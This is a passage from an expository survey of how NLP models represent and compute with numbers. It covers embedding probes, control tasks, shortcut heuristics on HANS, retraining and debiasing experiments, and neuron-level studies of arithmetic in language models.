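The amount of training data also affects the scores. For numbers up to 99, GloVe's RMSE was 2.23 for decoding but only 0.80 for addition, although addition depends on two values instead of one. This is probably because the decoding probe was trained on only 80 numbers, while the addition probe was trained on thousands of pairs.

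### Word pieces and padding

BERT's accuracy on the list maximum task fell from 0.95 for numbers up to 99 to 0.52 for numbers up to 9,999, the steepest fall of any pre-trained embedding. Wallace and colleagues suspected that BERT's use of word pieces caused the drop, because two numbers with similar values can split very differently. For example, "2000" might be a single piece because it is a frequently mentioned year, while "2187" splits into two.

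BERT also did poorly on other numbers that tend to split into word pieces. On list maximum with number words from "zero" to "ninety-nine", it scored 0.66, compared with 0.91 for word2vec. On decimals up to 999.9, it scored 0.51, compared with 0.75 for a trained character network. These results fit the explanation, but BERT differs from the other models in many ways, and the researchers did not isolate the effect of the word pieces. They also gave it bare numbers instead of sentences, which they acknowledged might make a language model behave strangely.

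Padding can misalign the digits in a character network's input. The network scans several characters at a time, so software fills out short words with blank symbols, usually on the right. With dots for blanks, "11" becomes "11···" and "110" becomes "110··". The first "1" is in the same position in both, although it means ten in one and a hundred in the other. Putting the blanks on the left, as in "···11" and "··110", lines up the units, tens and hundreds. This change greatly reduced the errors of the character networks that the researchers trained.

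### Numbers outside the probe's range

NAQANet had done badly when the numbers in DROP's paragraphs became unusually large, and Wallace and colleagues wanted to know whether other models had the same problem. They trained probes to find the largest number in a list, using numbers from 0 to 150, and tested them on larger ones.

| Embedding | Tested on 151–160 | Tested on 151–200 |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.14 | 0.11 |
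| GloVe | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| BERT | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| ELMo | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Character network, untrained | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Character network, trained (convolutional) | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Character network, trained (recurrent) | 0.88 | 0.82 |

GloVe's score of 0.19 is no better than guessing, even though the test numbers were at most ten above the training range. Decoding also failed when probes trained on numbers from −500 to 500 were tested on larger ones. The probe for BERT gave most of them a value near the top of the training range, while the probe for word2vec gave lower values as the numbers rose.

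However, these tests restricted the numbers the probe trained on, not those the embedding trained on. GloVe learned its vectors from ordinary text, which mentions 155 as well as 55. When the probe trained on numbers from across the range 0 to 999, GloVe scored 0.78 on list maximum. GloVe's vectors therefore probably contained information about numbers just above 150, but in a form that a probe trained only on smaller numbers could not decode. NAQANet's later layers may have had the same limitation, since they also learned mostly from small numbers.

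The task was easier for the character networks because the numbers from 151 to 159 differ only in their last digit. A network that has learned to compare 141 with 147 can compare 151 with 157 in the same way.

Models that learn addition directly, without a separate probe, still extrapolate poorly. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) found that such models were almost perfect on numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six published remedies often extended the range of lengths without preventing the collapse.

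### What a good score proves

The untrained character network scored 0.97 on list maximum for numbers up to 99, even though only the probe had been trained. For numbers up to 9,999, it did better than GloVe, word2vec, ELMo and BERT on both list maximum and decoding.

This is possible because a number's digits determine its value. The untrained network scrambles the digits but leaves different numbers distinguishable, and the probe can learn about place value from its own training examples. Wallace and colleagues took this as a sign that the design of character networks suits numbers. The result also makes ELMo's scores weak evidence that pre-training taught it about numbers, since ELMo starts from characters too. On the largest range, ELMo beat the untrained network only on addition.

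Training on DROP may also have added little to NAQANet's embeddings beyond what the digits already provided. Without GloVe, the embeddings scored 0.82 on list maximum for numbers up to 9,999, compared with 0.84 for the untrained network, and they were only modestly better at decoding.

GloVe and word2vec are better evidence that pre-training teaches something about numbers. They treat "75" and "76" as unrelated symbols and never receive the digits, so the probe could order numbers outside its training set only from what the embeddings had captured about their use in text. Random vectors, a fair baseline for these embeddings, scored no better than guessing.

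Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a general way to measure how much a probe does by itself. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELMo's vectors. Then they gave each word one of the 45 labels at random, which it kept wherever it appeared, and trained the probes again. These random labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

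selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 percent on the real labels and 92.8 percent on the random ones, for a selectivity of 4.5. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent and 71.2 percent, for a selectivity of 26.0. The larger probe's high accuracy on the real labels was therefore weaker evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang argued that a probe's accuracy depends on its own capacity to learn as well as on the representations it is given.

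The number probes were less open to this objection than most. A probe cannot work out randomly assigned values for numbers it has never seen, so testing on unseen numbers already rules out success by memorising. But a probe can still learn a general rule about digits, as seems to have happened with the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang had a similar result when they ran ELMo's character-based word vectors through an untrained network. A linear probe still identified parts of speech with 96.3 percent accuracy.

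Control tasks remain a common baseline, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as one. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that a score on random labels is due entirely to the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure that counts both a probe's accuracy and the effort it needs.

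Results also varied a good deal between runs, according to a note Wallace, Wang and colleagues published with their code. They reported that a simplified version gave somewhat different numbers but the same trends, and advised others to report the mean or median of several runs and to tune the probe for each embedding. The gap between BERT and GloVe on large numbers is too wide for such variation to explain, but it might explain ELMo's lead over GloVe on list maximum, where they scored 0.76 and 0.72 with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.02.

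### Whether a model uses what a probe finds

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models on a part of MNLI in which the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help the models choose a label. A probe still told past from present in new sentences 82.8 percent of the time for one of these models, compared with 82.9 percent for a similar model trained on an equally large sample of ordinary sentence pairs.

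Much of this information came from the GloVe vectors the models started with. With random starting vectors, the two scores fell to about 63 percent, still above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The researchers then inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings in an artificial language. The letter had nothing to do with the task, but a probe could detect it in the model's internal states with accuracy well above chance.

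NAQANet may also have failed to use information in its embeddings when answering comparison questions. The embeddings contain information about the order of numbers, but the model's answers to these questions hardly depended on the passage.

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) studies number sequences using probes, which test whether a value is present, and patching, which tests whether the output depends on it.

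### Distances between word vectors

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2019) reached a less favourable conclusion about GloVe and similar embeddings in *Exploring Numeracy in Word Embeddings*. Their main tests measured whether numbers with similar values have similar vectors, using the angle between the vectors as the distance. These tests did not involve training a probe. The table gives the percentage of the 2,260 tests of each kind that two embeddings passed. Skip-gram is one of word2vec's training methods.

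| Requirement | Random vectors | GloVe | Skip-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 is closer to 4 than to any other number | 0.04 | 18.4 | 8.9 |
| 3 is closer to 4 than to 5 | 49.8 | 62.9 | 55.4 |
| 3 is closer to 4 than to 1,000,000 | 49.3 | 84.0 | 96.4 |

The embeddings usually separated small numbers from huge ones but were poor at finer distinctions. Naik and colleagues also tested whether "3" is closer to "three" than to other number words. Most embeddings did no better than random vectors. The main exception was GloVe on the easiest version of the test. Wallace and colleagues probed digits and number words separately, so the probes' good scores do not imply that "3" and "three" have related vectors.

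The two papers measured different things, which is why they seem to disagree about whether GloVe captures the size of numbers. Suppose a table lists 300 facts about each of a thousand people, and one column gives their height. You can read anyone's height from that column, but the two people whose rows are most alike will seldom be the two closest in height. Similarly, the distance between two embeddings depends on the whole of each vector, whereas a probe can learn which parts to use. The layers of a reading model can learn this too, so the probe is the more relevant test for a model like NAQANet. Distance matters more for a system that compares the vectors directly, such as a search engine.

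Naik and colleagues suggested that embeddings capture information about a number's size from the words around it. In news articles and Wikipedia, the words that often follow numbers from 1 to 10 include "percent" and the names of months, while words such as "census" and "election" are more typical after larger numbers. The researchers also predicted each number's value from the values of its nearest neighbours. This explained between 41 and 83 percent of the variation for published embeddings, but as little as 12 percent for one they had trained themselves. Most of these results are consistent with embeddings capturing approximate size.

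Later researchers have asked both questions about newer models. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) traces interest in the subject to these two papers and studies models that embed whole sentences. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) finds that when large models judge how similar two numbers are, differences in both value and spelling affect the judgement. Telling the model to treat the numbers as integers reduces the effect of spelling but does not remove it.

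### Probes of large language models

For a while, probes of large language models recovered only approximate values. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) reports that linear probes could estimate a number's size from a model's internal states but not reconstruct the exact number.

Much of the problem was the linear probe. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik et al., 2025) builds on earlier findings that models represent numbers with waves. For a number *n*, the embedding contains components like sin(2π*n*/*T*) and cos(2π*n*/*T*) for several periods *T*. A wave with a period of 10 has the same value at 7, 17 and 27, so it identifies the last digit but not the others. Several waves together identify the exact number. A linear probe can only pick up a quantity that rises steadily with *n*, so it misses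 most of this information.

They used a probe designed to detect wave-like patterns and recovered the whole numbers from 0 to 999 almost perfectly from the embeddings of most of the models they tested. In control tests, the probe got nothing right with random vectors or with embeddings shuffled among the numbers. The probe did poorly on one model, OLMo 2 32B, but that model got only 0.05 percent of simple additions wrong, so its low probe score did not mean that it lacked the information.

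In a small Llama 3 model, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. When the researchers adjusted these four embeddings to fit the wave pattern, the model's error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6 to 13.0 percent. The experiment was tiny, but it connects what a probe reads to a model's answers.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended the method to numbers in ordinary sentences. In the Llama model they used to compare the two settings, probes trained on sentences also worked on arithmetic expressions, but those trained on arithmetic expressions did not work well on sentences. This is a reason to be cautious about any probe trained only on bare numbers, including the 2019 probes.

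However, waves alone are not evidence of a useful representation. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found them in every language model they examined, in GloVe, and in a plain count of how often each number appears in text. When they trained a model on ordinary text, a linear probe could read a number's last digit from its embedding about 87 percent of the time. This fell to about 36 percent when they swapped numbers between training texts, so that the numbers no longer matched the words around them. When they replaced each number with a random one drawn according to its frequency, the probe did no better than chance. The waves persisted in all three cases. These experiments support the idea that embeddings get some of their information about numbers from the surrounding words.

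Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found the sharpest contrast between the information in a model's internal state and the answers it gives. They asked models to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. They also trained linear probes to identify the larger number using the model's internal state just before it answered. The seven models they probed had 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The table shows accuracy in percent for four of them.

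| Model | Model's own answer | Probe | Model's own answer after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 |

Given a prompt with one worked example, Llama-2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number. When the researchers swapped the two numbers in that example, Llama-2 always chose the first. It was copying the position of the example's right answer and ignoring the numbers themselves, even though a probe trained on its internal state got 98 percent right.

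The comparison between the columns somewhat favors the probe, which trained on 8,000 comparisons, while the model had a single example. After fine-tuning on the same kind of comparisons, the seven models averaged 92 percent. A linear probe may also perform part of the comparison itself. If a state contains the logarithms of both numbers, the probe only has to subtract one from the other. But Yuchi and colleagues think that four of the models do make the comparison internally, because the probe was much more accurate on close pairs than the separately decoded values would allow.

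They could also read the size of single numbers, with a typical error of 2.3 percent for Mistral on their artificial questions and 19 percent on scientific papers. But a probe trained on either ordinary or scientific notation did much worse on the other, so the low error partly reflects the narrow test. They did not alter the internal states while a model was answering, which they list as a limitation.

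In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The models were accurate when the quantities were far apart but much less so when they were close. For one model, the true difference between two lengths explained 69 percent of the variation in its preferences overall, but only 2 percent on close comparisons. Two crude cues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, explained 82 percent overall and 76 percent on close comparisons. When the researchers altered the parts of the model's internal state that matched differences in numeral and unit, its answers shifted accordingly.

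## Retraining: is the data or the model at fault?

A model may fail HANS because its design cannot learn the right rule or because its training data lacked the examples needed to learn it. Researchers can test the first explanation by training the same design on different data. If the new model passes, the design was not the obstacle. This is little evidence of what the original model could do, since the new one learned from examples the original never had.

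McCoy and colleagues suspected that the training data was at fault, at least for BERT. They cited evidence that BERT handles subject-verb agreement well, which suggests it can already tell a verb's subject from its object.

### Adding examples that contradict the heuristics

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added 30,000 new pairs to MNLI's training set, which made it about 8 percent larger. The pairs followed the same thirty templates as HANS but repeated none of its test examples. Half of them contradicted the heuristics, which added about 15,000 such examples to MNLI's 261. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after retraining.

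| Model | Not entailed: lexical overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent | MNLI before | MNLI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 26 | 74 | 100 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| ESIM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 77.3 | 77.6 |
| SPINN | 90 | 100 | 100 | 67.0 | 63.9 |
| BERT | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84.1 | 84.4 |

Before retraining, ESIM had scored 1 or 2 percent on these groups and BERT at most 16. After retraining, both were also right on at least 99 percent of the entailed pairs, so they had not just switched to answering "non-entailment". Models with these designs could evidently learn to tell the two kinds of pair apart. The change barely affected BERT's score on MNLI, the ordinary test.

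DA is the exception because it ignores word order. "The authors were supported by the tourists" implies "The tourists supported the authors" but not "The authors supported the tourists". DA cannot distinguish the two hypotheses, so its design is at fault on these sentences, and no amount of training data would let it get both right.

DA's perfect score on the non-entailed constituent pairs is more surprising. It was possible because a single word in the premise reveals the label in those templates. "Because", "remembered" and "certainly" go with entailment, while "unless", "said" and "probably" go with non-entailment. Knowing what these words imply is part of the task, but HANS never pairs an "unless" premise with a valid hypothesis. A model could therefore score 100 percent by learning to reject every hypothesis after "unless", and BERT could have learned the same rule.

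### Sentence types left out of training

To test whether the models had merely memorised the templates, McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments, each time leaving six of the thirty templates out of the added data and testing the model on those six. The table shows BERT's accuracy, in percent, on some of the omitted templates after ordinary MNLI training and after training with the added data. The researchers left out the invalid and valid versions in each row together.

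| Premise contains | Invalid hypothesis: before | Invalid: after | Valid hypothesis: before | Valid: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adverb ("probably" or "certainly") | 8 | 84 | 100 | 96 |
| A phrase such as "behind the manager" | 25 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| A relative clause ("who the tourists saw") | 18 | 84 | 99 | 100 |
| A clause after a verb ("said that" or "remembered that") | 22 | 98 | 99 | 43 |
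| A clause after "unless" or "because" | 50 | 100 | 100 | 3 |

The first row is good evidence of transfer. The added data contained no adverb templates, but BERT usually rejected statements that were only probable and accepted those that were certain. It must have learned the adverbs' meanings elsewhere and, after retraining, relied less on word overlap.

In the last row, unlike the others, BERT switched from accepting almost every hypothesis to rejecting almost every one. This gave it 100 percent on "unless", but it also rejected 97 percent of the valid hypotheses after "because".

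When templates were left out of the retraining data, BERT's average accuracy on the fifteen invalid ones was 56 percent, up from 12 percent with ordinary training. On the fifteen valid ones, it fell from 98 to 73 percent. This loss offset much of the improvement, so overall accuracy on unseen templates rose only from 55 to 64 percent.

Passives show how added examples can create a new heuristic. When McCoy and colleagues added invalid passives to the training data but no valid ones, BERT's score on valid passives fell from 100 percent to 0. They suggested that BERT had learned from these examples to treat every passive premise as a case of non-entailment. When the added data contained both kinds, BERT got both right. Even then, it may have learned only that an invalid hypothesis begins with the same noun as the passive premise. That rule is correct for sentences this simple, and only a wider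 range of passives would expose its limits.

McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on the outside dataset of comparisons, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog. The added training data raised its accuracy on short non-entailed pairs from 28 to 73 percent, but on long ones only from 26 to 33 percent. BERT still got all the entailed pairs right, so the gain did not come from a general bias toward "non-entailment". The researchers thought the short pairs benefited more because most HANS sentences are short.

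### Training on larger numbers

Wallace and colleagues tried a similar remedy for NAQANet, whose answers to superlative questions had become much worse when the numbers in DROP's paragraphs were unusually large. For every comparative and superlative training question, they added a second copy of the paragraph, multiplying its numbers by a random whole number from 1 to 10 and then adding a random whole number from 0 to 20. For the test, they used multipliers from 11 to 20 and added numbers from 21 to 40. The table gives F1 scores.

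| Validation questions | Original numbers: ordinary training | Original numbers: added data | Larger numbers: ordinary training | Larger numbers: added data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative | 67.7 | 70.9 | 32.2 | 62.4 |
| Comparative | 76.4 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 76.8 |
| All | 49.2 | 49.3 | 41.4 | 45.8 |

The score on superlatives with larger numbers nearly doubled after retraining, so NAQANet's design could handle such numbers much better than the originally trained model did.

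Retraining did not necessarily teach the model to extrapolate. Wallace and colleagues described the method as turning extrapolation into interpolation. The multipliers in training and testing differed, but many of the resulting numbers overlapped. For example, a distance of 53 yards could become anything up to 550 in training, while one of 20 yards could become anything from 241 to 440 in the test. We can't tell from this experiment how the model would do on numbers in the tens of thousands.

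The added data also bear on whether NAQANet had associated particular distances with "longest" or "shortest". Once the multiplier varies, 240 yards may be the longest kick in one paragraph and the shortest in another, so such associations become less useful. The good score after this training makes it somewhat more plausible that the retrained copy, at least, compares the numbers. But a larger number is still more likely to be the longest distance, and a model could use that pattern without comparing anything.

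Retraining could recover little on comparative questions because, with ordinary training, larger numbers lowered the score by only 3.4 points, compared with 35.5 on superlative questions. NAQANet may seldom have used the numbers to answer comparative questions, since it gave the same answer to nearly all of them when researchers replaced the passage with an unrelated one. Another possible reason for the small drop is that comparing two numbers is easier than finding the largest of several.

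### One hundred copies of BERT

In these experiments, behaviour changed along with the data, but BERT's behaviour on HANS can also change a great deal when the data stay the same. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. The copies started from the same pre-trained model and differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting values of the small classifier that turns BERT's output into a label.

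Every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on MNLI's validation set. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1 percent of the examples. But the copies differed widely on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in HANS. The table compares their accuracy on these pairs, in percent, with that of the single copy in the original HANS paper.

| Type of pair | Original copy | Lowest of 100 | Mean of 100 | Highest of 100 |
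|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Prepositional phrase | 25 | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Relative clause | 18 | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| Conjunction | 39 | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| Passive | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

When two sentences differed only in that subject and object were swapped, the original copy of BERT answered as if the meaning had not changed. Another copy, with the same design, data and MNLI score, got two thirds of these pairs right. A claim about BERT in general therefore needs many runs. Some claims do hold across runs. No copy got more than 4 percent of the invalid passives right, or more than 3 percent of the pairs in which the hypothesis was the main clause of an "if" or "unless" sentence.

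Comparisons between models or training methods can also mislead. Across the 100 copies, accuracy on all the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs had a standard deviation of 12 points. If two methods had the same average accuracy and this same standard deviation, the difference between one run of each would have a standard deviation of √(12² + 12²), or about 17 points. A researcher who compared only those two runs could easily mistake luck for an improvement.

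The 100 copies of BERT ranged from 1 to 14 percent on the non-entailed subsequence pairs, where SPINN had beaten the other models by only 2 to 4 points. Differences this small between single runs are weak evidence about model design, so they give little support to McCoy and colleagues' argument that SPINN's somewhat higher scores were a sign of useful evidence in MNLI.

McCoy, Min and Linzen suggested that training on MNLI can lead to many solutions that fit the data about equally well, and that small chance differences determine which one a given copy of the model reaches. As remedies, they proposed models with stronger built-in preferences or training data that cover more kinds of sentence. On this account, the data and the model share the blame, because neither MNLI nor BERT's design settles which rule is right.

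Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for the layers where the copies diverge. They took the ten best and ten worst copies on lexical overlap and joined the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another. When they switched copies in the early layers, the combined model did almost as well on MNLI as an ordinary one. When they switched in the last quarter of the layers, accuracy fell significantly if the two copies came from different groups, but hardly at all if they came from the same group.

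The copies thus seem to share most of their processing and to differ mainly near the end. This fits the view that BERT has the relevant grammatical information and that fine-tuning determines whether the model uses it. Brown and colleagues called the better group "generalizing", but its accuracy was at most about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing between two labels.

### Training a model away from a shortcut

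If MNLI leaves several rules open, a training method might steer a model towards a better one without adding examples from HANS. One common approach is called product of experts. Researchers first train a weak model that can use only the suspected shortcut. During the main training, they multiply its probabilities by those of the main model:

*p*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *p*_shortcut(*y* | *x*) × *p*_main(*y* | *x*)

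Here *x* is a sentence pair and *y* a label. Suppose there are only two labels, and the shortcut model gives entailment a probability of 0.9 while the main model gives it 0.5. The combined probability is then 0.9. If entailment is the correct label, the combined error is small and the main model learns little from the pair. If it is the wrong label, the correction to the main model's scores is nine times as strong. The main model therefore learns mostly from pairs on which the shortcut fails. The researchers discard the shortcut model for testing.

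Ravuru and Srivastava compared this and other methods, using the surface features that UNMASK had found in MNLI. They trained each model three times, and the table gives average accuracy in percent. The weighted version also gives more weight to rare combinations of feature and label.

| Model and training | Not entailed: lexical overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent | All of HANS |
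|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 9.5 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 52.4 |
| BERT, product of experts | 54.3 | 15.3 | 29.0 | 63.8 |
| BERT, weighted version | 55.5 | 19.3 | 34.7 | 65.0 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 80.5 | 30.2 | 40.7 | 74.5 |
| RoBERTa, weighted version | 90.2 | 39.8 | 55.2 | 78.6 |

Training BERT with product of experts raised its accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs by about 45 points, while its MNLI score stayed within 1.2 points of the original. Accuracy on entailed pairs remained above 97 percent. The training data contained no HANS templates, so BERT cannot have improved by memorising them. MNLI must therefore contain some evidence for a better rule that BERT mostly did not use under ordinary training.

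The size of the gain is uncertain. The standard deviation between runs was 9.8 points for ordinary training and 18.9 for product of experts. The three ordinary copies also scored below the 28 percent that the earlier 100 copies of BERT averaged on the same pairs. The best of those 100 reached 55 percent with no special training, about the same as the average here after product of experts. On the subsequence pairs, the hardest, BERT still failed more than four times in five.

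In Ravuru and Srivastava's rewriting test, product of experts reduced the effect of removing the surface features by 52 percent on average, so roughly half of the measured reliance on them remained.

They also retrained only BERT's final classifier on balanced data. This did not make BERT more robust, which makes sense if the copies already differ in earlier layers. In another experiment, they erased the directions in BERT's internal states that corresponded to the shortcuts. Accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose, but accuracy on entailed pairs fell to 72 percent and the MNLI score dropped by about 15 points, probably because the erased directions carried information that the model needed.

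RoBERTa with ordinary training outperformed BERT with either version of product of experts in every column, so its more extensive pre-training probably helped more than these methods did. But larger models can still learn the overlap shortcut in fine-tuning. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) reports that large language models often had low confidence in the correct answer on non-entailed HANS pairs after ordinary fine-tuning. This happened much less often after fine-tuning on data altered so that overlap no longer helped predict the label.

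### Teaching the shortcut on purpose

The reverse experiment is to make the shortcut more reliable in the training data. Zhang and Pavlick (2025) did this in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* with Llama-2-7B, a language model far larger than BERT. They fine-tuned one copy to label MNLI pairs and another to write new pairs like those in MNLI, then trained the first copy further on the pairs the second wrote.

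They expected the generated pairs to strengthen the overlap heuristic. Complete overlap was more than twice as common in the generated data, at 1.5 percent of pairs compared with 0.6 percent in MNLI. But the heuristic was only slightly more reliable there, correct for 92 percent of the overlapping pairs compared with 90 percent in their MNLI training data. Training on a random sample of the generated pairs did not consistently lower the model's HANS score, although the score was usually higher when additional MNLI pairs were used instead.

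Zhang and Pavlick then selected generated pairs so that every entailed pair had complete overlap and no other pair did. After the model was trained on these pairs, its accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs fell towards zero. The design and the size of the training set were the same as before, so the selection of pairs must have caused the difference. This is stronger evidence than the low HANS scores of 2019 that data can produce the heuristic, because the researchers controlled how well overlap predicted the label.

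Changing the form of the input may also replace one shortcut with another. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) describes NLI models trained on graphs of each sentence's meaning instead of its words. The graphs contain no runs of words to match, so the subsequence heuristic is less likely to arise. But the graph for "The judge and the president advised the scientist" shares many elements with the graph for "The scientist advised the judge", even though the first sentence does not entail the second. The paper suggests that a model could learn to count the shared elements, though it does not test this directly.

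## Looking inside: how language models compute with numbers

The 2019 probes found information about a number's size inside models, but did not show which parts of a model, if any, used it. Finding out requires interfering with a model partway through a calculation. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues did this with four open language models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), and concluded that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Researchers who interfered with similar models in other ways have described a more orderly process.

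Nikankin and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. It treats any whole number below 1,000 as a single token, so given "226 − 68 =" it has to produce "158" in one step. With operands from 0 to 300, it got 97 percent of additions, 96 percent of subtractions and 84 percent of multiplications right.

### Finding the neurons that matter

Llama keeps an internal state for each token it reads and updates that state in each of its 32 layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one token's position to another, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) with about 14,000 neurons processes each position separately. The strength of a neuron's response to the current state is called its activation. The neuron then adds a fixed pattern to the state, scaled by that activation.

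The researchers located the important components by activation patching. They ran the model on a second problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and saved what every component produced. Then they ran "226 − 68 =" again, but replaced one component's output with the saved one. If that component matters, the model should become less confident in 158 or more confident in 38. Let *r* be the correct answer and *r*′ the answer to the second problem, and let *P* and *P*\* be the model's probabilities before and after the replacement. The effect is then

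*E* = ½ [(*P*\*(*r*′) − *P*(*r*′)) / *P*(*r*′) + (*P*(*r*) − *P*\*(*r*)) / *P*\*(*r*)].

Few attention heads had much effect. Three mattered for all four operations, and each copied one item (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the position of the equals sign. The MLPs in the second half of the network then computed the answer there. A probe could read the answer accurately only at that position, and only from layer 16 on. When the researchers kept the important components and replaced the output of all the others with an average, the model retained 96 percent of its performance, measured by its score for the correct answer.

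They then patched individual neurons. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5 percent) were enough for each operation, or 3,200 across 16 layers. The sets for different operations overlapped only partly.

### What a heuristic neuron does

When Nikankin and colleagues plotted a neuron's activation for every pair of operands, they often found a simple pattern. One neuron in layer 24 responded strongly to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its output raised the scores of the numbers in that range. They called such a neuron a heuristic and sorted the patterns into types.

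| Type | When the neuron responds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Modulo | An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | The first operand is even |
| Digit pattern | An operand or the result has certain digits | 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
| Identical operands | The two operands are equal | 68 − 68 |
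| Multiple results (division only) | The result is one of a few unrelated numbers | 4, 5 or 7 |

Several neurons can together identify an answer that none of them identifies alone. Suppose three neurons each raise the scores of a different set of numbers: those from 150 to 180, those ending in 8, and those with 5 in the tens place. Only 158 is in all three sets.

"Heuristic" therefore has a different meaning here than in the work on HANS. The lexical overlap heuristic produces a complete answer that is sometimes wrong, whereas a range neuron produces only part of an answer, and that part is correct if the neuron responds when it should.

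The researchers assigned 91 percent of the 3,200 neurons for each operation to at least one type of heuristic. A neuron matched a heuristic if the problems that most activated it overlapped by at least 60 percent with the problems the heuristic covers. This threshold is demanding for a heuristic that covers a narrow range of results, but weak for "the first operand is even". That heuristic covers half of all problems, so a neuron that responded at random would overlap with it by about 50 percent. Some of the 91 percent may therefore be loose matches.

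### Switching the neurons off

In one experiment, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that matched a given heuristic. Accuracy on problems the heuristic covers fell by an average of 29 points, from 95 percent, and fell less on other problems. They say the loss was only partial because other heuristics still support the right answer and some neurons do not respond to every problem they should.

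Their other experiment is more convincing. For each problem, they used the operands and the result to predict which heuristics would apply, then switched off the neurons that best matched those heuristics. Accuracy fell far more than when they switched off the same number of neurons whose heuristics did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, another of the four models, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

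The heuristics explain fairly well how Llama reaches a right answer, but not why it fails on one subtraction and succeeds on a similar one. The problems it got wrong matched more heuristic neurons on average than those it got right, so a lack of matching heuristics doesn't seem to explain the mistakes. The neurons' total support for the correct answer was, however, slightly lower on the problems it got wrong.

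The researchers tested published copies of Pythia from many stages of its training to see whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. They found no sign of one. In the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, switching off the matching neurons already caused a large drop in accuracy.

### Adding numbers on circles

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found two kinds of signal in GPT-2-XL, an older model fine-tuned to add numbers up to 260. It got 99.7 percent of new sums right. When the prompt was "Put together 15 and 93", some components raised the scores of all numbers near 108. Others raised the scores of numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a given number, such as all even numbers when dividing by 2.

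A rough size and a remainder are enough to identify a sum. If the true answer is 108, for example, an estimate less than 5 away is closer to 108 than to any other number ending in 8. The model seems to have worked in roughly this order, since its best guess in the middle layers was often within 10 of the answer before it became exact. Removing either the size signal or the remainder signal from the whole network caused errors.

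These signals are periodic, like the waves that later probes found in number embeddings. When trained on addition from scratch, the same network learned only the rough signal and was less accurate. With embeddings from a pre-trained model, it reached perfect accuracy on the test. Pre-training on ordinary text had evidently produced a representation suited to exact addition.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a procedure by which language models add numbers. They modelled the internal state for a number *a* as a combination of *a* itself and sine and cosine waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each sine and cosine pair places the number on a circle, and the circles together with the straight line for *a* form a kind of helix. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding angles, as on a clock, where four hours after ten o'clock is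 two o'clock. A network can do this by multiplying and subtracting, because cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

They traced how GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, adds two numbers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into an answer.

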